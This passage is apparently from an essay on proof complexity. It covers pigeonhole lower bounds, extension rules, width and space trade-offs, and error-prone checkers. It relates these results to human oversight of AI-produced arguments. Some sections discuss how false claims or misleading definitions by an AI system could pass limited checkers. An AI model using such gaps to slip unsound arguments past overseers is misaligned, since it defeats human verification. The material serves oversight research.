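The conclusion is logically true, because if everyone is Austrian, any person will do, and otherwise we can choose someone who isn't. But step 2 is invalid. Baaz and Gamsakhurdia set conditions on the whole proof that prevent such steps from leading to a false conclusion. One condition is that the individual in the faulty step must not appear in the conclusion. Aguilera and Baaz (2016), in *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter*, had already shown that a related system, which lets proofs move quantifiers within formulas, can shorten cut-free proofs by more than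 any exponential tower of fixed height.

A person checking one step at a time would reject the Gödel argument, so requiring every step to be sound has its own drawback. It can make proofs much larger, but only if the checker also refuses lemmas. If the checker allows lemmas, through the cut rule, one can turn a proof with faulty steps into an ordinary one by proving a lemma that repairs each faulty step, and the proof's size grows only linearly. For a human overseer, accepting lemmas is surely the better choice.

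People accept lemmas, as the philosopher George Boolos pointed out in his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*. In a passage quoted in Heck's *Explosion and Cut Required* (2022), Boolos argued that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in a system where one can't appeal to conclusions already established. The logician Harvey Friedman gave an example in the same discussion. An ordinary proof that induction holds for a property up to a tower of eight twos might fill ten pages, while a cut-free proof would not fit into the solar system. No sensible oversight scheme would ask for the cut-free proof, which no mathematician would try to write.

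We also don't know how often real arguments would grow this much. The known examples are artificial, and Friedman called finding familiar mathematical ones the "really interesting open issue". In at least one real case, removing abstract lemmas produced a readable proof. Van der Waerden's theorem states that if we colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced sequences of any length. Van der Waerden gave an elementary proof in 1927, and half a century later Furstenberg and Weiss found a short, elegant one that uses dynamical systems. Carbone and Semmes recount that the logician Jean-Yves Girard applied cut elimination to the later proof and recovered the elementary one.

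### Lemmas that nobody has the concepts for

Lemmas are harder to oversee when they use concepts no person has learned. Hetzl and colleagues suggest that central notions of mathematics, such as groups and vector spaces, arose when people noticed that many proofs shared the same steps. An AI system that worked through many proofs could find other common patterns and state its lemmas using properties that people have not named. An overseer who is willing to accept lemmas in a proof might still be unable to judge these.

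If the argument is formal, the concept has an exact definition, and a person can check each step by applying the definition without any feel for what it means. In the domino proof, for example, hardly anyone can picture a number of level 6, but the move from one level to the next takes a few lines and is the same every time. A concept with a long and irregular definition would be much harder to work with. An informal argument may not define the concept exactly, and then a person who doesn't understand the concept can't tell whether the lemma is true.

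Giving the concept a name doesn't solve this. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram imagines people learning chunks of a machine-found proof by rote and naming each one, much as medieval students memorised names for the forms of syllogism. He thinks there would be little point in this unless the chunks were connected to general concepts that are useful elsewhere. A memorised chunk might still help an overseer check that particular proof, but it would help little with the next one.

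The alternative is to teach the helpers the concept, but in a scheme like HCH they have little time for each question. If a concept takes a month to learn, somebody must restate the question in terms the helpers already know, which amounts to removing the lemma.

But an overseer may not need to learn every concept in a proof. Without level 1, checking the domino proof would be impossible. An overseer who understands level 1 but nothing higher can show that 0 has level 1, then 1, then 2, and so on up to 65,536, which implies that domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ falls. This takes 65,536 steps, or about 18 hours at one step a second. An overseer who also understands level 2 needs only 16 steps to show that 16 has level 2 and two more to reach the domino, which takes less than a minute at the same pace.

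## Restricting the concepts a proof may use

A checker can accept lemmas freely even if its language cannot express the useful ones. Resolution lets a proof reuse any clause it has derived, but no single clause can express that exactly three of ten variables are true, and resolution cannot introduce a name for a new property. The standard example of how such limits lengthen proofs is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without two sharing a hole.

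Let p(i, j) stand for "pigeon i is in hole j". A refutation starts from these clauses:

- For each pigeon i, "p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, n)", so every pigeon has a hole.
- For each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, "not p(i, j) or not p(k, j)", so no two pigeons share a hole.

With 100 holes, this makes 505,101 clauses about 10,100 variables. Armin Haken proved the exponential lower bound for these clauses in 1985, the first such theorem for resolution with unlimited reuse of lines. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi published a simpler proof in 1996, which implies that a resolution proof for 2,000 pigeons and 1,999 holes needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, or about 10³⁰.

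### Why resolution needs so many clauses

Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later explained this result with a general method based on the width of a refutation, which is the number of variables or their negations in its longest clause. They proved that if a formula with N variables and no clause longer than w₀ has a refutation with S clauses, it also has one of width at most w₀ plus a constant multiple of √(N log S). So if every refutation has width at least w, the number of clauses in any refutation is at least exponential in (w − w₀)²/N.

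To see why, call a clause wide if it contains more than d variables or negations. There are 2N variables and negations, so one of them appears in at least a fraction d/2N of the wide clauses. If we assume that this one is true, all the clauses containing it are also true and can be removed, and the rest of the proof refutes the formula under that assumption. After about (2N/d) log S such assumptions, no wide clauses remain. An inductive argument then removes the assumptions, and removing each one adds at most one to the width. Choosing d to balance the width limit d against the number of assumptions gives the square root.

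The theorem gives no useful bound when applied directly to the pigeonhole clauses, because they have about n² variables and some clauses contain n of them. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson therefore allow each pigeon only a short list of holes, say five. This sets the other variables to false, which cannot lengthen a refutation, so any lower bound for the restricted clauses also holds for the original ones. The restricted clauses have only 5(n + 1) variables in total and at most five in each clause. If we pick the lists at random, then with high probability, for some r proportional to n, every group of at most r pigeons has at least as many "private" holes as members, where a private hole is on exactly one member's list. Any such group therefore fits into the holes.

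Now give each clause C in a refutation a score, which is the size of the smallest group of pigeons that forces C to be true. A group forces C if C is true in every arrangement that gives each member a hole and puts no two pigeons in the same one. The scores behave as follows:

1. Each given clause has a score of 0 or 1.
2. The empty clause has a score above r, because any r pigeons fit and so can't force a contradiction.
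3. A clause derived from two others scores at most the sum of their scores.
4. The scores therefore can't jump from below r/2 to above r in one step, and some clause C has a score between r/2 and r.

This clause, C, must be long. Let i be a member of the smallest group that forces C, and let j be one of i's private holes. Without i the group no longer forces C, so there is an arrangement in which everyone in the group except i has a hole and C is false. Putting i into hole j, and removing any outsider who was there, gives the whole group holes, so C must become true. Only variables about hole j have changed, so C contains at least one of them. The same holds for every private hole, and there are at least r/2 of those, so C contains at least r/2 variables.

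Every refutation therefore has width proportional to n, so by the theorem its length is exponential in n. Some clause partway through the refutation has to list a fixed fraction of the holes individually, because a clause can't state a count instead.

### Adding up inequalities

Cutting planes proofs can use totals. Their variables are 0 or 1, and the rules allow a proof to add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them with rounding. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 if a particular pigeon is in a certain hole and 0 if not. The clauses that forbid two pigeons from sharing the hole become a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1, which add up to 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, which rounds down to a + b + c ≤ 1 because the left side is a whole number.

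We can add more pigeons in the same way. Suppose we know that a₁ + … + aₖ ≤ 1. We multiply this by k − 1 and add the k inequalities that pair the new pigeon with each earlier one. The result is k(a₁ + … + aₖ₊₁) ≤ 2k − 1, and dividing by k and rounding down again leaves 1 on the right. Once every hole has a total of at most 1, the grand total is at most n. But each pigeon contributes at least 1, so the grand total is also at least n + 1. The number of lines in this refutation grows like n³, no faster than the list of given clauses.

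Totals help only if the proof can express what it needs to count. One family of formulas describes a network of friends that contains k people who are all friends with one another, but in which everyone can be coloured with k − 1 colours so that no two friends match. The pigeonhole principle makes this impossible, with the k friends as pigeons and the colours as holes. But the variables record only who is friends with whom, who the ith member of the group is and which colour each person has. "The ith member has colour j" combines these variables, and no single inequality between sums of them expresses it. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes refutations of these formulas are exponentially large. A system that can write the combined statement as a formula can substitute it for p(i, j) in a short proof of the pigeonhole principle.

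### Naming a new arrangement

In 1976 Stephen Cook published a short refutation of the pigeonhole clauses that adds only the extension rule to resolution. This rule lets a proof name a formula and use the name from then on. Cook's idea was to rearrange the pigeons. Suppose n + 1 pigeons are sitting in n holes. Cook removes pigeon n + 1 and closes hole n. If another pigeon was in hole n, it moves to the hole that pigeon n + 1 left. This should leave n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still with one pigeon to a hole.

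1. For each remaining pigeon i and hole j, introduce the name q(i, j) for "p(i, j), or both p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)". The name means that pigeon i is in hole j after the move. Four short clauses express the definition.
2. Show that every remaining pigeon has a hole. If pigeon i was in one of the first n − 1 holes, it stays there. If it was in hole n, then pigeon n + 1 was not, so pigeon n + 1 left one of the other holes free and i moves into it.
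3. Show that no two pigeons share a hole. If i and k are both in hole j after the move, there are four cases. If neither moved, they already shared hole j. If just one of them moved, the other was sharing hole j with pigeon n + 1. If both moved, they were sharing hole n. The given clauses rule out every case.
4. The new variables now satisfy the original clauses with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeat the process with fresh names until two pigeons remain for one hole, which contradicts the last clause about sharing.

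Step 3 takes eight resolution steps for each pair of pigeons and each hole. Written out in full, the refutation takes n⁴ + n steps, which is about 1.6 × 10¹³ for 1,999 holes. A fast computer can carry out that many steps, but no computer could carry out 10³⁰. The argument is the same at every stage, so a person who accepts lemmas about every n has to check it only once.

The extension rule is safe because replacing each name with the formula it stands for would turn the proof back into one without names. Buss and Nordström match the rule to DRAT, a format SAT solvers use in practice to record their proofs when they simplify a formula before or during the search.

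### Counting without new names

Replacing the names in Cook's refutation with the formulas they stand for would make its lines enormous. Each q is defined from three of the original variables, each name at the next stage from three q's, and so on. With 100 holes there are 99 stages, so the last names would expand to formulas with 3⁹⁹ occurrences of the original variables, about 10⁴⁷. The pigeonhole principle therefore seemed a promising way to separate Frege systems from extended Frege, which is a Frege system with the extension rule.

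In 1987 Samuel Buss found a polynomial-size Frege proof that counts occupied holes instead of using the rearrangement. "One of the first m pigeons is in hole j" is a short formula for each m and j. When the next pigeon arrives, the occupied holes stay occupied and the new pigeon needs an empty one, so the count rises by at least 1. After n + 1 pigeons the count is at least n + 1, but there are only n holes.

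The proof needs a short formula for each binary digit of the count. If we add the holes one at a time, each total is nested inside the next and the formulas may grow as badly as before. Buss used what hardware designers call carry-save addition, which replaces three binary numbers with two that have the same total. One contains the column sums without the carries, and the other contains the carries. Each new digit depends on only three old digits. Eleven rounds reduce 100 one-digit numbers to two numbers, which the proof then adds in the ordinary way. Each round multiplies the length of the formulas by a constant, and the number of rounds grows only like log n, so the formulas stay polynomial in size.

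Frege systems can thus express counting even though their only connectives are "and", "or" and "not". Other candidates for a separation have weakened too. Cook had proposed the statement that if two n-by-n matrices multiply to the identity in one order, they also do so in the other. Pavel Hrubeš and Iddo Tzameret showed in 2012 that this statement has Frege proofs of size about n raised to a constant multiple of log n, which is far below exponential.

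### Formulas with few layers

Buss's formulas get deeper as the number of holes grows. A formula's depth is roughly the number of alternating layers of "and" and "or" in it, so "(a and b) or (c and d)" has depth 2. A constant-depth Frege system allows only formulas up to some fixed depth, however many holes there are.

Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that the pigeonhole principle has no polynomial-size proofs if the formulas in them are limited to any fixed depth. By the mid-1990s other researchers had strengthened this to an exponential lower bound on proof size. The exponent is a power of n, the number of holes, and that power gets smaller as the permitted depth increases, so deeper formulas may allow shorter proofs.

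To prove these theorems, we put most of the pigeons into holes at random, which settles most of the variables and leaves a smaller pigeonhole problem. An "or" with many parts probably becomes true because one of its parts is true, and an "and" with many parts probably becomes false because one of its parts is false. The formulas simplify layer by layer until each line depends on only a few of the remaining pigeons. Any few pigeons fit into the holes, so we can assign truth values to all the lines such that the given clauses are true and every rule leads from true lines to true lines. The contradiction is false under this assignment, so a short proof can't derive it.

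Some of these bounds have short proofs in a system with the same limitation. In *Res(log) Proves Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds*, Davis and Robere (2026) consider the claim that the pigeonhole clauses have a refutation of a certain exponential length, with lines of polynomial size and fixed depth. Written as a formula, this claim is huge because it needs variables for every line of the supposed refutation. They show that constant-depth Frege can refute it using only formulas much simpler than the system allows. A checker who can read only shallow formulas might therefore still be able to verify that the pigeonhole principle has no short, shallow proof.

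According to Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems and the lower bound problem for AC⁰[p]-Frege systems*, the principle itself has efficient constant-depth proofs if formulas may also contain the connective "at least k of the following are true".

### Counting remainders

Nobody knows whether a weaker form of counting would also help. Constant-depth Frege with counting modulo a prime p adds connectives that express the remainder when the number of true statements in a list is divided by p. For p = 2, they express whether that number is odd or even. Putting pigeons into holes at random does not simplify a formula with these connectives, because a single undecided variable in a list leaves its parity undecided.

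Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky got around this for circuits in 1987 by approximating each part of a circuit with a polynomial of low degree, in which no term multiplies many variables together. The polynomial gives the wrong value for a few settings of the variables. These errors do little harm in a circuit, but one faulty inference in a proof can be enough to derive a contradiction. In *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, Conneryd (2026) describes the corresponding problem for proofs as open ever since.

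Progress came quickly in the autumn of 2026, with much help from AI models. In September, *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) proved the first superpolynomial lower bound for unrestricted resolution over parities. A line in this system is an "or" of statements such as "an odd number of x, y and z are true". The theorem concerns a version of the pigeonhole principle in which the number of each pigeon's hole is written in binary. With n = 2ˡ holes and l at least 32, every refutation has more than exp(n/(32,768 l²)) lines. The smallest case this covers has about 4.3 billion holes and 4 × 10²⁸ given clauses, and a refutation needs more than 10⁵⁵ lines. A computer has checked the main results in Lean.

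Braun's method uses auxiliary variables to turn each line of a supposed short refutation into a low-degree polynomial equation. Removing these variables would normally break some of the inferences, so Braun multiplies every line by the same polynomial f, chosen so that the resulting errors disappear or follow from the given clauses. The refutation then ends with "f = 0" instead of "1 = 0". A separate argument shows that no low-degree derivation from the pigeonhole clauses can end with "f = 0", so the short refutation can't exist.

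A month later, Pang (2026) turned the idea into a general relation in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*. The relation uses the polynomial calculus, a system whose lines are polynomial equations. If every polynomial calculus refutation of a formula with n variables has degree at least D, then every refutation of that formula in resolution over parities has size at least exponential in D²/n. This has the same form as the relation between width and length, with degree in place of width. The relation also covers remainders modulo other primes, and lines that are "or" statements about polynomials of any fixed degree.

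Pang also showed that very strong lower bounds on degree would give lower bounds on proof size for constant-depth Frege with modular counting. On October 30 Conneryd proved a degree bound strong enough for depth 2, using formulas made of random clauses with k variables each, where k grows with n but no faster than log n. Depth-2 refutations of these formulas have size at least n to a constant multiple of √k, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. For depth 3, the degree would have to be even closer to n/2. Conneryd proved that these random formulas have refutations of degree slightly below that, so extending the result to depth 3 this way would require different formulas.

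Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret (2026), in *AC⁰[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove That Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds Are Hard*, found formulas that, for infinitely many sizes, have no polynomial-size proofs in constant-depth Frege with modular counting, at every fixed depth. However, they could not show that the formulas are tautologies, and a formula that is sometimes false has no proof of any size. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page that tracks such questions, still listed the general problem as open on December 5.

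### The limit of current knowledge

No one has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for full Frege systems. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* notes that every known technique has failed despite decades of research. So no one has separated Frege from extended Frege, since a separation would require statements whose Frege proofs must be long. The table compares the systems.

| Proof system | What a line may contain | Pigeonhole proofs | Best lower bound for any statement |
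|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | an "or" of variables and negations | exponential | exponential |
| Cutting planes | an inequality between sums | polynomial | exponential |
| Resolution over parities | an "or" of statements about odd and even | exponential in the binary version | exponential (2026) |
| Constant-depth Frege | a formula with few layers | exponential | exponential |
| Constant-depth Frege with modular counting | the same, with remainders | unknown | superpolynomial at depth 2 (2026) |
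| Frege | any formula | polynomial | none above polynomial |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with new names | polynomial | none above polynomial |

Conneryd observes that lower bounds for proofs have usually come after lower bounds for circuits of the same kind. The algebraic result of November 2026, VP ≠ VNP, concerns circuits that add and multiply. It does not provide the missing circuit lower bound because, as Computational Complexity explains, it implies no corresponding separation for circuits made of "and", "or" and "not", which may be much more powerful.

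Another result of that autumn limits how large a lower bound for all proof systems could be. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per clause can be true takes time exponential in n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that, for any fixed clause length, the new algorithm runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. A complete record of a run that ends in "no" counts as a proof under Cook and Reckhow's definition, because a computer can quickly check each step. Some proof system therefore has proofs of less than exponential size for every contradictory formula with a fixed clause length. Resolution does not, since the restricted pigeonhole clauses, with five variables each, need proofs of exponential length. The result does not refute the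 conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which requires only that proof size grow faster than any polynomial.

### Checkers who can define terms

The growth in proof length has therefore been proved only for checkers limited to a restricted set of concepts. For checkers who may use any propositional formula, it is still a conjecture. Most complexity theorists expect it to hold because they expect NP and coNP to differ, but they have not yet proved that any specific true statement lacks short Frege proofs.

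People can count and define new terms, so none of the exponential bounds for the pigeonhole principle applies to an ordinary human reader. An overseer could reintroduce exponential growth in proof length by restricting the format of explanations. Suppose an AI system has to justify its answers with if-then rules about a fixed list of facts. "If a and b, then c" is the clause "not a, or not b, or c", so the overseer has in effect chosen resolution. An argument that depends on counting might then be too long to write down, although it would take only a paragraph if the system were allowed to use totals or introduce terms.

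Definitions also let a proof avoid deeply nested sentences, which are hard to read. Hardly anyone could follow a formula with eleven rounds of addition nested inside it, but a proof can name the result of each round and use that name in the next. With the extension rule, even resolution can simulate every Frege system, though the lines of a resolution proof are still plain "or" statements.

A person can check a formal definition by confirming that the name is new and that its formula uses only earlier names. Definitions in ordinary language need more care, because words already have meanings. If an AI system defines "trusted code" as code that passed a certain test, a reader may later take "trusted" to mean more than that. A large number of definitions can also be a burden. Cook's refutation for 100 holes introduces 333,300 names, but a reader can cope with them because they all follow one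 pattern. An AI system's definitions might follow no pattern, and the reader would then have to look up hundreds of thousands of unrelated terms.

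## Limiting how much one step may contain

A reader who looks up a definition has to keep it in mind while reading the line that uses it. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so an oversight scheme is likely to require short steps. Short steps are easy to judge, but they may make the whole proof much longer. In some cases it becomes longer than a proof that goes through every possible case.

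### Lines, chains and blackboards

The usual measure of how much a resolution line contains is its width. When lines may be any formula, the measure is line size, the number of symbols in a line. The depth of a proof is the number of steps in its longest chain of reasoning. The ten-line refutation from the first section has width 3, because line 2 contains three variables, and depth 4, because its longest chain passes through the derived lines 6, 8, 9 and 10.

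None of these captures how much a checker must remember. Pudlak illustrates this with a lecturer who must keep each lemma on the blackboard until the last step that uses it. The space of a proof is the size of the smallest blackboard on which someone could present it. Berkholz and Nordström (2018), in *Supercritical Space-Width Trade-offs for Resolution*, count space in clauses. By that count, the ten-line refutation needs room for four clauses, provided the lecturer writes each given clause only when a step needs it and then erases it.

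If every step has only one premise, the length of the longest line measures space. The chain of conjunctions that turns a Frege proof into a tree nearly meets this condition, since each of its lines contains all the formulas held in memory at that point.

### Narrow lines and long proofs

A limit on width also limits how long a refutation needs to be. With 100 variables and at most three in a clause, only 1,313,601 clauses are possible, and no refutation needs to derive the same clause twice. If a refutation of width 3 exists, a person checking one line a second could check one within about 15 days. In general, if a formula with n variables has a refutation of width w, it has one with at most n^(cw) lines, where c is a constant.

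However, a short refutation may have wide lines. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that a polynomial-length refutation of short clauses in n variables can be converted into one of width at most a constant multiple of √(n log n), but their conversion can make the refutation exponentially longer. *A trade-off between length and width in resolution* (Thapen, 2014) shows that no other conversion can always avoid this. Thapen's formulas have polynomial-length refutations, but every refutation within that width bound has exponential length, so a checker must handle either wider lines or exponentially many lines. Even the bound allows several hundred entries in a line for 10,000 variables, ignoring the constant.

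### What forgetting costs

The growth can be worse than exponential, because a checker who can't hold much has to forget things and work them out again. *Supercritical Tradeoffs for Monotone Circuits* (Göös, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a row of n brackets, some red and some blue. The first is a red opening bracket and the last is a blue closing bracket. Every bracket has a partner of its own colour, and the pairs nest correctly. Somewhere in the row, a red closing bracket must then stand immediately before a blue opening bracket. This is because, if every pair inside another pair is erased, the remaining pairs stand side by side, starting with a red pair and ending with a blue one, so at some point a blue pair directly follows a red pair.

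Suppose a questioner looks for that point by asking an opponent about one position at a time. Each answer gives the bracket at that position and the position of its partner. A questioner who remembers everything needs at most n questions. A questioner with less memory must forget some answers, and the opponent may answer differently when asked the same question again. The least memory the questioner needs to always win corresponds to the width of the narrowest refutation, and the number of questions corresponds to its depth.

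The questioner can win while remembering only about log n brackets, by repeatedly asking about the middle of the gap between a red pair and a blue pair. However, Göös and colleagues proved that every refutation this narrow has a depth greater than any polynomial in n, so in the worst case the questioner must ask far more than the n questions that would suffice with unlimited memory.

Berkholz and Nordström call this kind of result a supercritical trade-off, in which restricting one measure pushes another above its worst case for unrestricted proofs. An early example concerns tree-like refutations. Without a limit on width, a formula with 20 variables always has a tree-like refutation with at most about two million lines, because each branch can test every variable once and record the results. With a limit of three variables per clause, there are 9,921 possible clauses, and one branch might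 have to pass through most of them, so the only general upper bound on the tree's size is about 2 to the power 9,921.

Some trees do grow this way. In *An Ultimate Tradeoff in Propositional Proof Complexity*, Razborov (2015) constructed, for a wide range of k, formulas with n variables that have refutations of width proportional to k. Every tree-like refutation of these formulas has size at least exponential in n raised to a power proportional to k, even if its lines may be much wider than k. If k grows with n, this bound is doubly exponential.

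The construction starts with a formula that is hard for tree-like proofs, such as a pebbling formula, and replaces each variable with the statement that an odd number of the variables in some small set are true. These sets are drawn from a pool much smaller than the original list of variables, so they overlap. A narrow line mentions too few variables to exploit the overlaps, so for narrow proofs the new formula is about as hard as the old one, although it has far fewer variables.

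The new formula is also very long. Berkholz, Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2024), in *Supercritical Size-Width Tree-Like Resolution Trade-Offs for Graph Isomorphism*, point out that the size of Razborov's formulas is n to a power proportional to k, so the growth is only about exponential in the size of the formula. De Rezende, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler–Leman*, removed this weakness. They found formulas of size S for which every tree-like refutation within 1.4 times the minimum width has size at least exp(S^2.4). If that bound held at S = 1,000, the tree would have about 10 to the power 6.9 million lines, whereas a tree with no limit on width would need at most about 10³⁰¹. But 1.4 is a small margin, and the theorem does not rule out a small tree for a checker who can read lines 1.5 times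 the minimum width.

Letting the checker reuse lines prevents this explosion, because narrow refutations with reuse are never very long, but the reused lines have to stay on the blackboard. Berkholz and Nordström constructed formulas that have refutations of width w, but every refutation of roughly that width needs space n to a power proportional to w. Without a limit on width, space for little more than n clauses is always enough. Making each line easier to read can therefore greatly increase the number of earlier lines the checker must keep.

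Limiting the length of chains can also make refutations much larger. Göös and colleagues used the bracket example to derive formulas that have refutations of size n^(c log n), for some constant c, but whose refutations of polynomial depth all have exponential size.

### Any sentence up to a fixed length

A clause is a poor model of what a person can read, since people can follow other kinds of sentence if they are short enough. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a checker closer to such a reader. A line may be any formula with at most s symbols, and a step is valid whenever the new line follows from one or two earlier lines, however hard that may be to see. The refutation must be tree-like.

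For this checker, some contradictory formulas only slightly longer than s have no refutation of polynomial length. The limit s can be anything from just under n² to 2 to a power just below n, where n is the number of variables. The formulas have size at most s^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number chosen in advance. The theorem shows that a formula drawn at random from a large family is hard in this sense with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

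The formulas are about finding people who are all friends. There are k groups of n people, and a coin toss decides whether any two people from different groups are friends. The formula encodes the claim that we can choose one person from each group so that all those chosen are friends. It has a variable for each person, meaning "this person is chosen", and its clauses require a choice from each group and forbid choosing two people who are not friends. With 40 groups of 1,024 people there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible selections, but each needs 780 friendships, so the expected number of successful selections is 2⁴⁰⁰/2⁷⁸⁰ and the claim is almost certainly false. To cover the larger values of s, de Rezende and colleagues use fewer variables, by writing the number of the chosen person in binary, and make friendships rarer.

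The proof that trees must be large gives each selection a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each given clause about two people who are not friends rules out the selections that contain both. The contradiction at the root rules out every selection, so the clauses at the leaves must together do the same. If each leaf rules out selections with only a tiny part of the total weight, the tree must have many leaves.

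Equal weights are not good enough. A given pair of people appears in one selection in n², so equal weights show only that the tree has at least n² leaves. De Rezende and colleagues use weights that can be negative and nearly cancel within each leaf:

1. Give each pair of people a score of 1 if they are friends and −1 if they are not.
2. For each selection, take sets of pairs from it and multiply the scores in each set. The empty set counts as 1. The weight of the selection is the sum of these products, divided by the number of selections.
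3. All the selections at one leaf contain the same two people who are not friends. Adding this pair to a set reverses the sign of its product, so the set with the pair cancels the set without it.

If we used every set of pairs, everything would cancel and the total weight would be 0. The construction therefore uses only sets in which a small group of people includes at least one member of every pair, which keeps the total weight close to 1. At a leaf, a few sets have no partner to cancel them because adding the pair would exceed the limit, but in a random network their products add up to very little.

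The limit on line size is used in a counting argument. A refutation might divide the selections into unusual collections, chosen to suit the network, on which the leftover products add up. For any one collection fixed in advance, the probability of this is less than 2⁻ᵐ, where m is close to n². A short refutation with short lines can describe too few collections for any of them to have a reasonable chance of working. With fair coins, every tree-like refutation therefore has length at least n^(c log n), where c is an unknown positive constant. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, it is about 10³⁰ if c is ignored.

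The argument depends only on how many different lines are possible, so it holds for any set of allowed lines that is small enough and fixed before the coin tosses. For example, the lines may express counting statements, which allow short refutations of the pigeonhole clauses. This bound still holds when the checker accepts such statements, unlike many of the exponential bounds in the previous section.

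If lines can be slightly longer, so that one line has room for the whole formula, the refutation can join the given clauses together one at a time. The second-to-last line contains all of them, and the contradiction follows from it in one valid step. The refutation then has about as many lines as there are clauses, but the whole difficulty of the problem is in a single step that no person could judge. An ordinary Frege system has fixed rules, so that step would need a proof of its own, and nobody has been able to show that such a proof must be long.

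De Rezende and colleagues leave open what happens when a proof may reuse lines. The conversion from general Frege proofs to trees does not settle the question, because it makes the lines too long.

### Line size and human attention

This theorem is the closest proof complexity has come to modelling a checker with a limited attention span. It assumes the checker can recognise every valid step between two short sentences, which people cannot do. Its other assumptions make the checker weaker than a person, who can reuse results and name long expressions. The theorem does not cover proofs that introduce names, because it requires every line to be a formula in the original variables.

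Counting symbols is also a crude way to measure how much attention a step requires. A list of 500 names in alphabetical order is easy to read, while an unfamiliar formula with 30 symbols may take an hour. The questioner in the bracket game is perhaps a better model of working memory, because the limit is on what the questioner remembers between questions. A person with pencil and paper escapes that limit too, but a scheme like HCH could reimpose it if each helper sees only a short message and never the other helpers' notes.

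The theorem also gives no figures for problems of a realistic size. For lines of about n symbols, its proof requires the number of groups to be less than roughly the sixtieth root of n. With 4 log₂ n groups, that holds only if each group contains more than 10²⁰⁰ people. A more careful proof might lower that threshold, but for now the theorem is evidence about growth, and an overseer can't use it to work out how short a step may safely be.

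### Checkers who make mistakes

People want short steps largely because they make fewer mistakes checking them, but a proof with more steps gives them more chances to make one. Suppose a person wrongly rejects a correct step 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The 41-line domino proof then passes with probability 0.99⁴¹, or about 66%. A correct proof of 1,000 lines passes about once in 23,000 attempts. For the 5,168-step pebbling refutation to pass nine times out of ten, the person could wrongly reject only about one step in 49,000.

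Repeating each check corrects independent errors with relatively little work. If five people check each step and the majority decides, the 1,000-line proof passes 99% of the time, for five times the work. But people who find the same step confusing tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote does not correct that. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

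Zhang and colleagues analyse when it helps to split one large check into several small ones. In their model, a person questions an AI system about a fixed claim and accepts the claim only if it passes every check. Let c be the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, and let q be the probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each further check multiplies this bound by the same factor, so false claims become less likely to be accepted. But a true claim must also pass every check, and if total effort is fixed, more checks leave less effort for each one.

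In their worked example, the person must check whether the product of two 20-by-20 matrices A and B equals a third matrix C. The person can multiply A by B directly, which takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, or choose a random column t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If AB and C differ in some entry, changing one particular digit of t changes the difference between the two results, so at least one of that digit's two values exposes the error. Each random check therefore catches a false claim at least half the time. Five checks take 11,700 operations in total.

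The aim is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. With the same total effort for both methods, the model gives these bounds:

| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets. Four would let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. But Zhang and colleagues chose the error rates for illustration and did not test any people. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

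The second example is less favourable to small checks. A conference schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The person checks requirements at random and judges each one correctly 90% of the time. A bad schedule may violate only one requirement, so each check has less than a 1% chance of exposing it. Reducing the chance of accepting such a schedule to 5% requires 332 passed checks, and a correct schedule would pass all 332 with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

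The matrix checks work so much better because each one tests every entry of the product at once. An ordinary proof divided into steps is more like the schedule, since a false argument may contain only one bad step. To have a 95% chance of catching one bad step among 5,168, a person who never made a mistake would need about 15,500 independent random checks, three times the work of reading every step once.

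## Refusing an axiom that shortens proofs

Two people who accept the same rules of inference and can read lines of any length may still disagree about an axiom, a statement that a proof may use without justifying it. Without the disputed axiom, some theorems have no proof, and others may have only proofs that are far too long to write down.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel drew attention to this in 1936. The simplest example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They describe zero, addition and multiplication, and they allow mathematical induction for any property that one can state in those terms. A googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Let G be this statement:

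"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

Gödel had shown earlier how to build such self-referring statements out of ordinary arithmetic, by using numbers as codes for texts.

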